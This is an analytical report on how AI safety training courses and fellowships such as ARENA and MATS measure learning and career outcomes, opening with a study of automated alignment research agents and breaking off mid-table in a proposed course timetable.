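If AI systems can do a task well enough, learning to do it unaided may be a poor use of a trainee's time. *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner), from the Anthropic project that produced the results on ten known alignment failures, describes in detail how much of the work AI can now do.

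For each failure, such as agreeing with a user's mistaken belief, five AI agents first read a shared survey of the literature. Each agent proposed a training method, wrote a short paper describing it, and trained a small model for about 30 minutes. A separate program scored the model on several benchmarks (standard tests), and the agent used the result to choose its next method. This continued for up to 48 hours. The score for one benchmark was

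$$\text{share of gap closed} = \frac{\text{score after training} - \text{score before}}{1 - \text{score before}}$$

A model that improves from 0.6 to 0.7 closes a quarter of the gap to 1.0. The researchers combined these shares across benchmarks with a geometric mean, which multiplies them and takes a root, so a method scored zero overall if even one benchmark showed no improvement.

The agents cost about $4 an hour each, compared with $150 for the human researchers, and took 6.4 hours on average to outscore the best human idea. The comparison favored the agents, because the humans couldn't revise their ideas after seeing results and the agents' score was the best of roughly 150 attempts. Even so, a trainee whose main skill is implementing a known method on a known benchmark now competes with agents that cost far less.

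The project only partly supports the usual conclusion that trainees should spend less time on implementation and more on research judgement. Proposing a promising method also takes judgement, and the agents did that without needing the researchers' ideas. People decided which failures mattered and how to measure them. They read about 25 examples and 25 model responses before accepting each benchmark, and they kept one benchmark hidden to check the results. That work affected the outcome, because methods optimised on just one benchmark didn't generalise.

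The argument for still teaching implementation is that people learn to recognise bad results partly by producing some. *Borrowed expertise* (Brookings, 2026) argues more generally that today's experts built their judgement through routine work that AI now does. Shen and Tamkin's result on debugging supports this argument, since people who had fixed their own errors were better at finding errors in other code. Autor's result is also consistent with it, but experienced lawyers differ from junior ones in other ways besides having written more drafts.

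Chen and colleagues' data contain a good test of such judgement. They rejected any method that clearly reduced a model's general abilities, and all ten methods they reported passed this check. Yet all ten models got worse at following instructions, five of them by 9.5 to 12 points. The methods passed because each fall was within the margin of error of a 200-question test, but ten falls out of ten are unlikely to be chance. The researchers acknowledge that their check rules out a collapse but doesn't certify that abilities are unchanged.

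To notice this, a trainee has to understand what a confidence interval can hide, but doesn't need to be able to write the training code from memory. Shen and Tamkin similarly left code-writing questions out of their quiz because an AI query can easily fix a syntax error. None of these experiments compared people who learned to judge research by implementing it with people who learned without implementing it, so we can only guess how much hands-on work a trainee needs. It seems safer to cut practice in syntax and library calls than practice in finding out why a result is wrong.

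The case for cutting is even weaker for problems that nobody can score. Chen and colleagues limit their conclusions to failures that benchmarks or automated audits can measure, and they name eliciting latent knowledge as a task outside that scope. An agent working on it would have no reliable score to improve, so its supervisor would have to judge the agent's argument directly.

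## Skill gains reported by training courses

Training courses for alignment researchers mostly measure learning by asking participants how much they have learned. ARENA has published such results for six of its courses since 2023. Participants' confidence rose a great deal in all six, but it is much harder to tell how much their skill improved.

### ARENA's before-and-after surveys

Twenty-nine people took ARENA's seventh course in January and February 2026. ARENA chose 25 of them from about 370 applicants and added four from earlier rounds. They rated their own skills from 1 (complete beginner) to 10 (complete expert) before the first day and again on the last. The average rating rose from 3.7 to 7.0 in interpretability, from 4.0 to 7.0 in reinforcement learning and from 4.5 to 7.9 in evaluations.

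Participants were even more confident about specific tasks. Their average confidence rating rose from 4.2 to 8.7 for finding circuits inside a model, and from 6.1 to 9.3 for building a DQN agent, a standard reinforcement-learning exercise. They rated their enjoyment of the course at 9.7 out of 10 on average, and 21 of the 29 gave it a 10.

ARENA asked the same questions in its other recent courses:

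| Course | People | Interpretability | Reinforcement learning | Evaluations | Enjoyment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fifth (spring 2025) | 28 | 3.4 → 6.1 | 3.2 → 6.4 | 3.9 → 7.5 | 9.3 |
| Sixth (autumn 2025) | 27 | 3.7 → 6.1 | 3.2 → 5.8 | 4.2 → 7.0 | 8.9 |
| Seventh (winter 2026) | 29 | 3.7 → 7.0 | 4.0 → 7.0 | 4.5 → 7.9 | 9.7 |
| Eighth (summer 2026) | 26 | 3.7 → 6.4 | 3.0 → 6.0 | 3.7 → 7.3 | 8.8 |

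ARENA's staff called the seventh course's results the best since they started running the program. That course had the highest final ratings, but its participants also started higher in two of the three topics. Ratings in reinforcement learning and evaluations rose slightly more in the fifth course.

ARENA's staff thought the seventh group's high self-ratings fitted their impression that it was unusually strong. The eighth group rated itself lower at the start, and the staff suggested this was because its many doctoral researchers from other fields were especially conscious of how much they had to learn, not because the group was weaker. Both explanations could be right, but if confidence depends that much on a person's background, comparing cohorts' self-ratings won't show which course taught more.

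The gaps between the final ratings in the table may also be due to chance. If individual ratings have a standard deviation of two points, the difference between two cohorts of this size has a margin of error of about 1.1 points, and almost all the gaps are smaller than that.

Results from before 2025 are harder to compare. In autumn 2024, ARENA had 33 participants give scores out of 7 for their confidence in specific tasks, but reported the scores only for the end of the course. The averages were 5.64 for interpretability, 5.44 for reinforcement learning and 6.0 for designing evaluations. In the survey after the 2023 course, 14 of 16 people strongly agreed that they had gained the practical skills they would need in their ideal job, and the other two agreed.

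### The estimate of nine weeks of self-study

Participants in the seventh course guessed that learning the material alone would have taken them 9.4 weeks, compared with the four weeks the course took. Other groups since 2024 gave similar answers, from 9.3 weeks in the fifth course, according to ARENA, to 10.8 in the sixth. The participants hadn't tried learning the material alone, and they made these guesses just after a month with lectures, partners and teaching assistants.

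ARENA could check the guess by timing some of the people who study the material alone. By late 2023, more than 300 had joined its Slack group for remote learners. Their times might not be typical, because people who choose to study alone may be faster or more persistent than average.

The estimate of weeks saved also assumes that everyone would have finished without the course. TARA's *Widening AI Safety's Talent Pipeline* reports that the 19 people who completed the part-time course put their chance of getting through the ARENA curriculum alone at 41.8% on average, and nine of them put it at 30% or less. A participant in ARENA's eighth course said that its main benefit was the structure and motivation to do the work at all, more than the speed, and an estimate of weeks saved doesn't measure that benefit.

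Before-and-after ratings exaggerate what the course added for some participants, because a large rise can include a lot of learning that would have happened anyway. In the eighth course, ratings for evaluations rose the most of the three main topics, from 3.7 to 7.3, but participants estimated that they could have learned that week's material alone in 1.3 weeks, the shortest estimate for any topic.

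### Skills, contacts and confidence

ARENA also asks participants to name the most valuable thing they gained. The staff counted 46 mentions in the answers from the seventh course: 14 of skills and knowledge, 12 of personal connections, 12 of confidence, six of career prospects and two of the final project. In the sixth course, participants mentioned connections (14) and confidence (13) more often than skills (11). Skills made up a larger share in the eighth course, with 18 of 39 mentions.

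Participants in the seventh course gave their highest rating, 9.9, to being based at the London Initiative for Safe AI, an office they shared with other AI safety researchers. They rated the teaching 8.9 and the exercises 8.7. Changing the order of problems and worked solutions would do little for the contacts participants make. A course with ordinary exercises could therefore still be very popular, so its overall rating is weak evidence about how to teach.

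Job offers are a poor measure of learning for a similar reason. ARENA reports that six of the 26 people who finished its eighth course had full-time positions in AI safety starting within four months, but all six had their offers before the course began. Two others had started hiring processes as a direct result of attending. In the fifth course, most of the eight people with confirmed offers already had them on arrival.

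### What a self-rating can show

A rise of three points is probably at least partly real. Someone who had never built a DQN agent has good reason to feel more confident after spending a day building one.

But the person built it with a partner, hints, a teaching assistant and a file of solutions. Doing the same thing alone a month later is a different skill, as the exam results of Turkish pupils who had practised with ordinary GPT-4 showed.

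The eighth course is a milder example. Participants' average confidence in designing evaluations rose from 5.0 to 8.1, but some still wanted more guidance on what separates a strong evaluation from a weak one. They may not have been the ones who reported high confidence. Even so, anyone unsure how to choose a baseline will struggle to judge the quality of their own evaluations.

Participants may also come to use the rating scale differently during a course. Suppose a participant rates herself 5 in interpretability on the first day. By the last day she has learned how much more there is to know, and thinks she was really a 3 at the start. She now rates herself 7. The survey records a gain of two points, but by her new standard she has gained four. Several people in the sixth course told ARENA that their ratings understated their progress in this way.

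ARENA tried to check this by asking the next two groups how accurate their starting ratings had been. In the seventh course, about a third thought they had rated themselves too high, a third too low, and a third accurately. In the eighth, most thought their ratings had been about right, a significant minority said they had rated themselves too low, and only two people said too high.

This is some reassurance about the starting averages. If a third of the seventh group had rated themselves two points too high and another third one point too low, the average would have been only a third of a point too high. The eighth group's answers suggest that its starting ratings were, if anything, a little low, so its gains may be slightly overstated. People in the sixth course had worried about the opposite.

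However, participants said only whether their initial ratings had been too high or too low, not by how much. These answers are also self-ratings, and someone who has just worked hard for five weeks has a motive to remember starting from a low level. ARENA has not similarly checked the final ratings, which matter just as much.

Research on other kinds of training gives little reason to rely on self-ratings. In 2010, Traci Sitzmann and colleagues published a meta-analysis of 166 studies that asked people in education and workplace training to assess their own knowledge. The ratings were only moderately related to how much people had learned, and more closely related to how motivated they felt.

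Self-ratings are therefore a poor way to identify which participants learned most. The group average could still be roughly right if individual errors cancel out, but not if enthusiasm for the course raises everyone's ratings. ARENA's results show that enthusiasm isn't the whole explanation, since the eighth group enjoyed its course less than the seventh but reported almost the same average rise across the three topics (3.1 points compared with 3.2).

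### Why a harder lesson can get lower ratings

Self-ratings are especially risky for comparing teaching methods, because a method can change how learning feels as well as how much people learn. Louis Deslauriers and colleagues showed this in a 2019 experiment with physics students at Harvard. They randomly assigned some students to a polished lecture in which the instructor solved problems, and others to an active class in which students tried the same problems in small groups before seeing the solutions. The students swapped formats for a second topic.

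Students scored higher on a test after the active class than after the lecture, but felt they had learned less. The researchers think students took the effort of working things out as a sign that they were learning badly, and the smoothness of the lecture as a sign that they understood it.

The active class was a short version of problem-first teaching. If ARENA gave half of a cohort an open problem each morning and the other half a worked solution, then compared the two groups using its current survey, the group with worked solutions could report larger gains even if it had learned less.

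Ratings can also err in favour of the harder method. The student teachers who invented their own criteria for judging learning journals were more interested but learned less, so a survey of interest would have favoured their method. Because the error can go either way, a designer can't correct it by adding a few points to the harder method's ratings, and somebody has to test what people can do.

### Tests, marked assignments and judged projects

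ARENA gives applicants a coding test in the style of LeetCode, a website of short programming puzzles, but uses it only to select participants.

Repeating that test at the end would be easy but not very informative, because it measures general programming, which the course doesn't teach. Scores might even fall, because ARENA favours people who do well on the test, and some of them will have been lucky. Suppose two sittings of the test correlate at 0.7 and the people ARENA accepts scored 1.5 standard deviations above the average applicant the first time. If their ability stayed the same, their expected score the second time would be only about 1.05 standard deviations above that average, and the course would seem to have made them worse. A fairer starting point would be a different test on the course's subjects that everyone takes after ARENA has chosen them.

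After ARENA's 2023 course, organisers O'Rourke and McDougall wrote that they wanted to measure learning by methods other than self-reporting. They proposed judging final projects on depth of understanding, originality, teamwork, clarity and code quality. Three years later, ARENA's published evidence of learning still consists mainly of participants' ratings.

In 2022 the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, ran ML Safety Scholars, a ten-week online course mostly for undergraduates. Students completed graded programming and written assignments and took a final exam. Woodside's *ML Safety Scholars Summer 2022 Retrospective* reports that most students did well on the exam, but it gives no scores and no results from the start of the course for comparison.

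The grades were hard to interpret because students who failed an assignment could resubmit it, and nearly all of them then passed. Among the 63 graduates, grades had no significant relationship with whether someone had previously taken an online machine-learning course or advanced mathematics. Resubmission may have hidden the differences, or weaker students may have been among the 41 people who dropped out. The course's survey covered every graduate because their final payment depended on completing it, but it left out everyone who had dropped out.

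The staff also suspected 19 students of plagiarism, which was more common among those who were struggling. This was before ChatGPT existed. A course that uses exercises as a test now has to supervise them, or at least ask students to explain their code.

Each week, TARA participants rated how confident they were that they could explain the main ideas to a newcomer. They were moderately to very confident in most weeks, and least confident after the week on a model trained on the board game Othello. A teaching assistant could easily turn this question into a test by picking two participants a week and asking them for the explanation.

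BlueDot Impact, which runs online courses for people new to the field, has judges score participants' final projects. Jones (2024), in *AI Alignment June 2024 course retrospective*, reports that half of the participants submitted a project and the judges rated 56% of these as high-quality. So 28% of all participants produced a high-quality project, compared with 15% in the course that started in March.

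BlueDot had given the June group much more help with their projects, including templates for the proposal and the write-up, examples of good past projects, weekly goals and clearer instructions for giving each other feedback. Jones thinks these changes may explain why more people stayed until the end. He also thinks the proposal template in particular improved participants' sense of which research ideas are good. For most people, he says, it went from "poor" to "okay".

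These results suggest that structure helps beginners even on an open-ended project. But the two groups were different people, and BlueDot had just begun recruiting judges formally, so the judging standard may have changed. A template can also improve a project without teaching the participant to plan research. To find out whether participants had learned this, BlueDot would have to ask them for a second proposal without the template.

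The course also included comprehension questions, but participants marked their own answers. Jones thinks participants picked up knowledge of alignment techniques very well, but that the course did an "okay, but not excellent" job of teaching skills such as critical thinking and writing.

### Comparison groups and variation in teaching

A good test would show how much participants had improved, but not how much they would have improved without the course. *Do AI safety talent programmes work?*, a review of 17 programs on the Effective Altruism Forum, found that every program that tries to measure the course's own effect relies on participants' estimates. All 17 score their applicants, reject most of them and keep their contact details. According to the review, they could therefore compare applicants who narrowly got in with those who narrowly missed out.

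The two groups would be similar, but at ARENA they would be very small. With ten people on each side of the cut-off, the margin of error would be about 0.9 standard deviations. Combining five courses would reduce it to about 0.4, which is small enough to detect a large benefit but could miss a moderate one. ARENA would also have to persuade rejected applicants to take a test. Some would take similar courses or get into ARENA later, which would make the course look less useful than it is.

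A lottery among suitable applicants would make the groups more comparable, and organisers of technical courses elsewhere have run such experiments. For example, the World Bank's *Decoding Bootcamps* describes a randomised trial of a coding boot camp in Medellín, Colombia.

Career figures are as hard to interpret as self-ratings when there is no comparison group. BlueDot Impact advertises that 25% of its graduates get "impactful roles" within six months. *Zac Broeren's Quick takes* reports that nine of the 15 TARA graduates tracked from 2025 obtained a fellowship or a job in AI safety within a year. TARA had 19 graduates that year, so the true share could be anywhere from 47% to 68%, depending on the four it didn't track. The course takes 14 Saturdays, and people willing to spend that much time studying alignment were already more likely than most to end up working on it.

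Even a perfect comparison of people who took ARENA with people who didn't wouldn't show which parts of the teaching work. Everyone in a cohort hears the same lectures and gets the same exercises, hints and solutions. Participants differ in how soon they open the solutions, but they choose this themselves.

Smaller courses have the same problem. ML4Good (2026) announced two nine-day technical camps for September and October, one in Britain and one in France, each with about 20 people. Boot camps of similar length made no detectable difference to life-science doctoral students. If one camp started with problems and the other with worked solutions, nobody could separate the effect of the method from differences between the two groups and their teachers. Randomly assigning people within each camp to one method or the other would solve that, but with only about 40 people in total, the comparison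 could detect only a very large effect.

ARENA came closest to comparing two ways of teaching in 2025, when it reversed the previous course's order and taught reinforcement learning before evaluations. Staff noticed no substantial difference in how people engaged with the two topics, but the two courses had different participants and used different rating scales.

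## Careers, publications and mentor ratings reported by research fellowships

Research fellowships can measure things that a five-week course can't, because fellows spend about three months on a project where mentors see them work, many publish something, and most then look for a job. MATS has released an unusual amount of data on this. The data gives a fair picture of what fellows go on to do, but much less evidence of what they would have done without MATS.

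### The 2024 survey of MATS alumni

In early and mid-2024, MATS surveyed alumni of its first four programs, which ran from winter 2021–22 to summer 2023. Seventy-two alumni (46%) replied. Of these, 49% had a job or internship in AI alignment or control and 29% were doing alignment research independently, a total of 78%.

Nobody knows what the other 54% of alumni were doing, but arithmetic limits how much they could change the result. If *q* is the share of non-respondents doing alignment work, the share among all alumni is

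$$0.46 \times 0.78 + 0.54\,q$$

The share doing alignment work would be about 36% if none of the non-respondents did it, 57% if they were half as likely to do it as the respondents, and 90% if they all did. Counting only jobs and internships, the range is 23% to 77%. The lower limits are surely too pessimistic, since some people are too busy doing research to answer surveys.

Some of the percentages depend on very few people. MATS first reported that 7% of respondents, or five people, worked on making AI more capable, then corrected this to 1.4%, or one person. Of the other four, two had not completed the program in the period covered, and two had replied after MATS compiled its statistics.

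Among respondents, 68% had published alignment research during or after the program, most commonly as posts on LessWrong, a discussion forum without formal peer review. When MATS asked what difference the program had made, 78% said their publication "possibly" or "probably" would not have happened without it. That figure combines two quite different answers, because someone who chose "possibly" may think the work would most likely have happened anyway.

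Ten percent said MATS had sped up their publication by more than six months, and another 14% said by one to six months. John Wentworth thinks his stream saved its median participant three years, a much larger effect, but he was judging the quality of people's ideas rather than when they published.

MATS also found that 30% of alumni would have taken part without a stipend, which was $4,800 a month in summer 2023. In *Do AI safety talent programmes work?*, the evaluator Laura Thomas-Walters argues that people this motivated are the most likely to have entered alignment research anyway. That is plausible, but these alumni may also have been willing to work unpaid because they expected to learn a lot from a mentor they couldn't otherwise reach.

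Among MATS alumni, 82% called their peers the most valuable part of the program or a significant part of its value, and 72% said this of mentorship. The mentors who provided less value generally had little time for their fellows or little mentoring experience. This is some evidence for giving fellows more guidance, although it reflects what alumni felt they gained. A few people also described drawbacks. One thought they might have improved more as an engineer by staying in their previous job, and another said the program had made them feel they didn't belong in the field.

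### Newer figures on careers and publications

Most of the newer data come from 31 analyses that MATS (2026) produced to plan its selection of fellows for autumn 2026. The analyses draw on internal records and list no author. The front page gives a generation date of 10 May 2026 and has a note about a data problem "saved to project memory", which suggests that an AI assistant wrote at least some of the text. The written summaries sometimes contradict the tables beside them. The tables are usually more reliable, though they also contain mistakes.

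*Where do MATS alumni go?* covers a survey from the third quarter of 2025, which 123 alumni answered. According to its summary, alumni mostly credit MATS with giving them connections and credentials, and mention skills less often. But in the table, skills come first:

| What alumni gained from MATS | Mentions |
|---|---|
| Research or technical skill | 32 |
| Stronger résumé | 30 |
| Professional connections | 24 |
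| Reference from a mentor | 21 |
| One-to-one support from staff | 13 |
| Other | 6 |

Combining résumés, connections and references, which total 75 mentions, makes the summary easier to defend. But the table has more mentions than respondents, so people could choose several answers, and those 75 mentions may come from far fewer people.

The survey's figures on employers are unusable. Among 18 respondents from one group, 94% supposedly worked at an AI safety organisation and 100% at a frontier lab (a company that builds the most advanced models), but few jobs fit both descriptions. The publication figures are more believable. About 64% of the 106 respondents in the analysis said they had published since the program, though the analysis counts a missing answer as a "no".

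The analysis gives no response rate. In its call for applications to the ninth program, MATS said it had trained over 450 people. If it sent the survey to all of them, about 27% replied, so non-response is a bigger problem than it was in 2024.

According to the same call, 80% of alumni who graduated before 2025 were working on AI safety or security. MATS used the same figure in a 2026 announcement, although its count of papers had risen from over 115 to over 200. Neither source gives a method for the 80% figure, so it isn't clear whether anyone had checked alumni's careers again before the announcement.

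A tracker of alumni publications avoids the problem of non-response because it doesn't depend on alumni answering a survey. MATS's *Do application features predict post-program publications?* gives results for people who finished after the main program and for those who stayed for an extension:

| Program | No extension: fellows | Published | Extension: fellows | Published |
|---|---|---|---|---|
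| Fifth (winter 2023–24) | 26 | 54% | 25 | 76% |
| Sixth (summer 2024) | 42 | 62% | 33 | 94% |
| Seventh (winter 2024–25) | 27 | 70% | 46 | 80% |
| Eighth (summer 2025) | 21 | 48% | 75 | 63% |
| Ninth (winter 2025–26) | 87 | 14% | – | – |

Across the fifth to eighth programs, 69% of fellows had at least one publication. The figure for the ninth program is low mainly because its fellows had only about six months to publish, while those from the sixth had about two years.

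Of the fellows who stayed for the extension, 75% published, compared with 59% of those who didn't stay. The extension may well have helped, since it gave them more time, funding and mentoring. But MATS decides who gets an extension, and fellows whose projects are going well are more likely to want one and to be good candidates. This selection could explain the entire gap.

### What mentor ratings measure

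Mentors watch fellows make decisions for months, so their ratings could capture research judgement that an exam would miss. After the winter 2023–24 program, mentors told MATS that 77% of the 56 fellows they evaluated could publish a first-author paper at a top conference. They thought 41% could get a job offer from a lab's safety team and 16% could found a research organisation.

MATS could check these forecasts. The tracker lists a publication of any kind for 33 of the 51 fellows (65%) whose last program was that one or its extension. The mentors' forecast therefore looks optimistic, although a fellow may be able to write a conference paper and never do so.

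Mentors have since rated fellows on domain skill, research execution, knowledge of AI safety, and mission alignment (roughly, commitment to the program's goals). MATS's *Has selection quality improved across cohorts?* gives average ratings of 7.20, 7.34, 7.16 and 7.52 out of 10 for the sixth to ninth programs. The share of fellows averaging at least 8 varied from 22% to 40%, a wider range than the 25–35% in the summary.

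A rating of 7.5 doesn't show how much a fellow learned, because there is no rating from the start of the program to compare it with. It's also hard to compare one mentor's 8 with another's 7. Many mentors have only one or two fellows, whom they chose themselves, so a low rating also reflects badly on the mentor's choice.

The four mentor ratings overlap, so together they give less information than four unrelated ratings would. MATS's *Are mentor evaluations measuring one thing or four?* applies *principal component analysis*, which finds the weighted sum of the ratings that captures the most variation between fellows. This sum would capture 25% of the total variation if the ratings were unrelated and 100% if they always rose and fell together. It captured 62%, 60%, 66% and 69% in the sixth to ninth programs. The weights were nearly equal, so the sum is nearly equivalent to a simple average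 of the four ratings.

If every pair of ratings has the same correlation *r*, the share captured is

$$\frac{1+3r}{4}$$

so 60% to 69% corresponds to correlations of about 0.47 to 0.59. A fellow with a high rating for commitment will usually also have a high rating for research execution. That may be accurate, since committed people may do better research. It may also be a *halo effect*, in which a good overall impression raises every rating. To tell these apart, MATS would need a second rater or a measure that doesn't depend on the mentor's impression.

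In the eighth program, the common factor accounted for about two-thirds of the variation in ratings of research execution. The remaining third includes random error as well as anything specific to research execution. So if a new teaching method improved only research judgement, the improvement could easily fail to show up in these ratings. A method that only made fellows more enthusiastic might appear to have made them better researchers.

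Fellows also write a research plan, which reviewers grade. MATS's *Is SRP/FRP a useful program-quality signal?* reports that reviewers' and mentors' scores had correlations of only 0.23, 0.11 and 0.06 in the seventh, eighth and ninth programs. The scores should agree somewhat if both groups are good judges of research judgement. Each program had fewer than 100 fellows, so all three correlations could be due to chance. The plans' scores were also almost unrelated to whether fellows later published. The grading rubric changed for the ninth program, and a plan may show something different from three months of daily work. Still, neither score is safe to use alone as a measure of research judgement.

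MATS mentors presumably differ a lot in how much they tell fellows to do. Comparing fellows who were closely supervised with those given more freedom would not isolate the effect of guidance, because each mentor also picks the fellows, sets the kind of project and gives the ratings.

### How selection can produce good outcomes

MATS's *How many applicants made it to each stage?* counts 2,203 applications and 126 offers for summer 2026, an acceptance rate of 5.7%. A program this selective could have impressive alumni even if it taught them nothing.

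Suppose applicants' scores correlate at 0.5 with how well they later do research, and the program admits the top 6%. If the scores follow a bell curve, the admitted applicants' scores will average about two standard deviations above the mean for the whole pool. They should do about one standard deviation better at research than the average applicant, even if the program has no effect. Anyone who attributed that difference to training would conclude that the program had a very large effect.

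MATS's data show that applications predict mentor ratings poorly, which at first sight suggests that its selection can't be this good. *What application features predict mentor-eval scores?* states in its summary that application data explain less than 25% of the variation in ratings. Its table gives 8% for the seventh program, 34% for the eighth and 26% for the ninth.

Even the higher figures partly reflect noise, because a statistical model with many predictors and few people will fit some of it. The analysis appears to use five predictors for the seventh program and nine for the others. With nine predictors and 55 fellows, random predictors would explain about 17% of the variation on average. The standard adjustment reduces the three figures to roughly zero, 23% and 12%. The summary's "less than 25%" may therefore be about right, though not for the reason it gives.

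Selection may still have a substantial effect despite the weak prediction among fellows. Only admitted applicants have mentor ratings, and they resemble one another in whatever MATS selected for. Similarly, height helps people become professional basketball players but is a poor guide to which professionals score most. In the example above, a correlation of 0.5 among all applicants would fall to about 0.22 among those admitted, so the application score would explain about 5% of the variation between fellows.

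This *range restriction* also helps explain what MATS calls the CodeSignal paradox, after a commercial coding test it gave applicants. MATS's *Does the CodeSignal paradox replicate across cohorts?* reports that when someone who passed selection was randomly paired with someone who didn't, the one who passed had the higher coding score 70% to 78% of the time. But among fellows, the correlations between coding scores and mentor ratings were only −0.11, −0.18 and 0.02. Applicants who got in despite a weak coding score probably had other strengths, which would push the correlation down further. MATS concludes that it should drop the test or give it less weight. That may be right, but these correlations don't show that the test is useless for choosing among 2,000 applicants.

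The evidence that selection matters is more direct for publications. In MATS's eighth and ninth programs, reviewers' scores for applicants' existing publication records were the strongest single predictor of whether fellows published afterwards. The predictive model was tested on the same small groups MATS used to build it, so its accuracy is probably overstated, but it is unsurprising that people who have already published tend to publish again.

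### Comparisons with people who narrowly missed out

*Do AI safety talent programmes work?* found no published comparison with rejected applicants for any of the 17 programs it covered. Only two of the programs gave a response rate for the survey behind their claims.

MATS already has a suitable comparison group. In summer 2026, mentors ranked 189 applicants as people they would consider taking. MATS made offers to 126 and put the remaining 63 on a waiting list. Those 63 are much more like fellows than the other 2,000 applicants are. If about 60% of each group were working in AI safety 18 months later, the comparison would have a margin of error of around 15 percentage points. One cohort could detect a large effect on careers, but detecting a modest one would take several.

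Mentors preferred the people who got offers, which would bias the result in favour of MATS. The result could also be biased against MATS, as at ARENA, if people on the waiting list get similar training later. Reapplying is common. MATS's *Do returning applicants do better than first-timers?* reports that 569 of the summer 2026 applicants had applied before.

Thomas-Walters thinks applicants close to the cut-off differ little in ability. She cites a senior researcher's later assessment of 60 junior AI safety researchers, in which one of the two strongest performers had initially been rated "below average". This supports comparing fellows with applicants who narrowly missed the cut-off, though one person's recollections are weak evidence of how accurate selection is.

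Ryan Kidd of MATS replied that MATS mainly aims to get talented people into AI safety faster, and doesn't expect that every fellow placed in the field needed the program to get there. He opposed choosing fellows by lottery because mentors volunteer their time and want the strongest candidates. He also objected that MATS's most important results take 6 to 18 months to appear, while he thinks the field has only a few years before AI reaches human-level general ability. These are reasonable objections to a lottery, but looking up what past applicants are doing now wouldn't deprive any mentor of a preferred fellow. Kidd said MATS was working on a new impact analysis and that the funder Coefficient Giving had done detailed evaluations of MATS but hadn't published them.

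A harder problem is that a few people may account for most of a program's value. In its review of summer 2023, MATS considered it plausible that one to five fellows produced most of the impact. A near-miss comparison provides little evidence about such people, because they were probably well above the cut-off. Thomas-Walters answers that outstanding applicants are also the most likely to succeed without a fellowship. If both are true, the program's most impressive alumni are poor evidence of its effect.

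Even a successful comparison would not show whether the field gained a researcher. If a fellow gets a job that an equally good candidate would otherwise have taken, the program has not increased how much work gets done. To find out, someone would have to ask employers how good their next-best candidate was.

### Results from other fellowships

AI Safety Camp, which puts people new to the field into project teams, commissioned the most detailed outside evaluation. Arb Research's *Impact Assessment of AI Safety Camp* (2024) used a survey and a search for what 101 participants in three online camps had done before and after attending. Arb Research did the search to counter the bias in who answers surveys.

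Of the 101 participants, 21 had published nothing on AI before the camp and went on to publish work unrelated to their camp project. The evaluators removed those who already had research experience in AI or a related field, which left eight (7.9%) who had plausibly changed career because of the camp. In the survey, four of 24 respondents said the camp had been pivotal. If it was pivotal for none of the people who didn't reply, the share would be four in 249, or 1.6%. Arb Research settled on a range of 5–10%.

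The 7.9% figure is still a judgement about what would have happened without the camp. Someone with no research experience might have entered the field anyway, and an experienced machine-learning researcher might have moved into safety because of the camp. With only 101 people, chance alone could put the figure anywhere from about 4% to 15%. Arb's directors had also attended the camp, and one of them, Gavin Leech, is the evaluation's example of a typical researcher the camp produced. They commented on the report, but the investigation was independent.

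In the evaluation's survey, 71% of respondents worked in AI safety or had a side project in it, but the best estimate of the share of people the camp brought into the field was about 8%. A program's outcome figures can therefore be accurate and still be much larger than its effect. The ratio may be different for MATS, which is longer, more selective and takes people who are further along.

Other fellowships provide much less detail:

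| Program | Reported outcome | People behind the figure | Time since the program |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATS, first four programs | 78% doing alignment work | 72 replies (46%) | About 6 months to 2 years |
| MATS, spring 2024 extension | 61% full-time in AI safety | Cohort of 36 | About 5 months |
| AI Safety Camp | 71% in AI safety, including side projects | 24 replies (about 10%) | Varied |
| LASR Labs | 90% have gone on to work in AI safety or security | Not given | Not given |
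| SPAR | Most projects lead to papers or preprints | Not given | Not given |
| Anthropic Fellows | Over 35% joined Anthropic full-time | Not given | Not given |

The extension figures come from a MATS retrospective, which also found that 75% of fellows had published a paper, forum post or codebase. LASR Labs, a London fellowship with 12 to 16 people per cohort, uses its 90% figure in recruitment posts but had published no report to support it when Thomas-Walters did her audit. The phrase "have gone on to work" could include someone who spent three months in the field and left.

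SPAR is a part-time, remote program in which mentors lead three-month projects. In *Research program for AI risks*, SPAR counts projects rather than people in its claim about papers. If a team of five publishes a paper, that may reflect the mentor and the strongest member more than what the other four learned. SPAR reports that its spring 2026 round had more than 130 projects, so an exact count would be useful.

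When Anthropic launched its fellowship, it aimed for every fellow to produce a paper as first or joint first author within six months. More than 80% of the first cohort produced papers, according to Built In's *This Anthropic Fellowship Offers $3,850 a Week*, though the company had planned for only 10 to 15 fellows.

Anthropic's figure for fellows who joined the company also depends on its own hiring decisions and how many vacancies it has. A fellowship lets an employer watch a candidate work for months, so it could lead to many good hires even if it taught them very little.

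Adding up different programs' successes would count some people and organisations more than once. Christopher Clay's *Where do AI safety fellows go?* examines more than 600 LinkedIn profiles from nine fellowships, which he thinks cover a third to a half of their alumni. About a fifth had done more than one fellowship. Marius Hobbhahn, who co-founded Apollo Research, which tests AI models for dangerous behaviour, says Apollo wouldn't exist without MATS. AI Safety Camp's organisers say two of Apollo's founders are alumni of their program. Both programs may have been necessary, but a funder who adds their results together will count Apollo twice.

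## A program design that follows the evidence and a trial that would test it

No one yet knows which teaching methods work best for alignment researchers, but experiments in other subjects suggest that the method should depend on what trainees are learning. To learn a new procedure, they can study worked solutions that leave out more steps each time. For a few important concepts, they can struggle with a problem for an hour and then have a lesson on it. Once they pass a short test, they can move on to open problems with feedback from a mentor.

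### A five-week course

The first week covers neural networks, and anyone who passes a test on them can skip it. The next three weeks cover interpretability, reinforcement learning and evaluations. Each week, trainees spend Monday to Wednesday on taught material and Thursday and Friday on an open problem. They spend the fifth week on another open problem, so open problems take up as many as 11 of the 25 days.

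This leaves less time for exercises than ARENA has, so the new course has to cut some. ARENA's interpretability week already had about nine days of material, according to *How to work through the ARENA program on your own*, a guide by a former participant. Some people in the eighth course told ARENA that they got only about halfway through. The guide rates building a transformer as very important and most of the later days that week as optional. The new course would keep the transformer, induction heads and linear probes, and make superposition and sparse autoencoders (a tool for separating features that share neurons) optional.

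Trainees attempt a problem before the lesson for only four concepts, in line with Kapur and Roll's advice to save this method for three to five concepts a semester. Two of the four are taught in the interpretability week. The third, in reinforcement learning, is why training often penalises a model for drifting too far from its original behaviour. The fourth is agreement between graders, taught with the exercise that leads to Cohen's kappa.

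The faded exercises shouldn't need much new writing. Callum McDougall already writes the complete code first, so he could delete one line for the first exercise and several for the next.

### The interpretability week, day by day

ARENA's day runs from 10:00 to 6:00, with lunch at 12:00 and a break at 3:30, according to a former teaching assistant who wrote *A Proposal for a Better ARENA*. The same hours would give this timetable:

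| Day | 10:00–12:00 | 1:00–3:30 | 4:00–6:00 |
|---|---|---|---|
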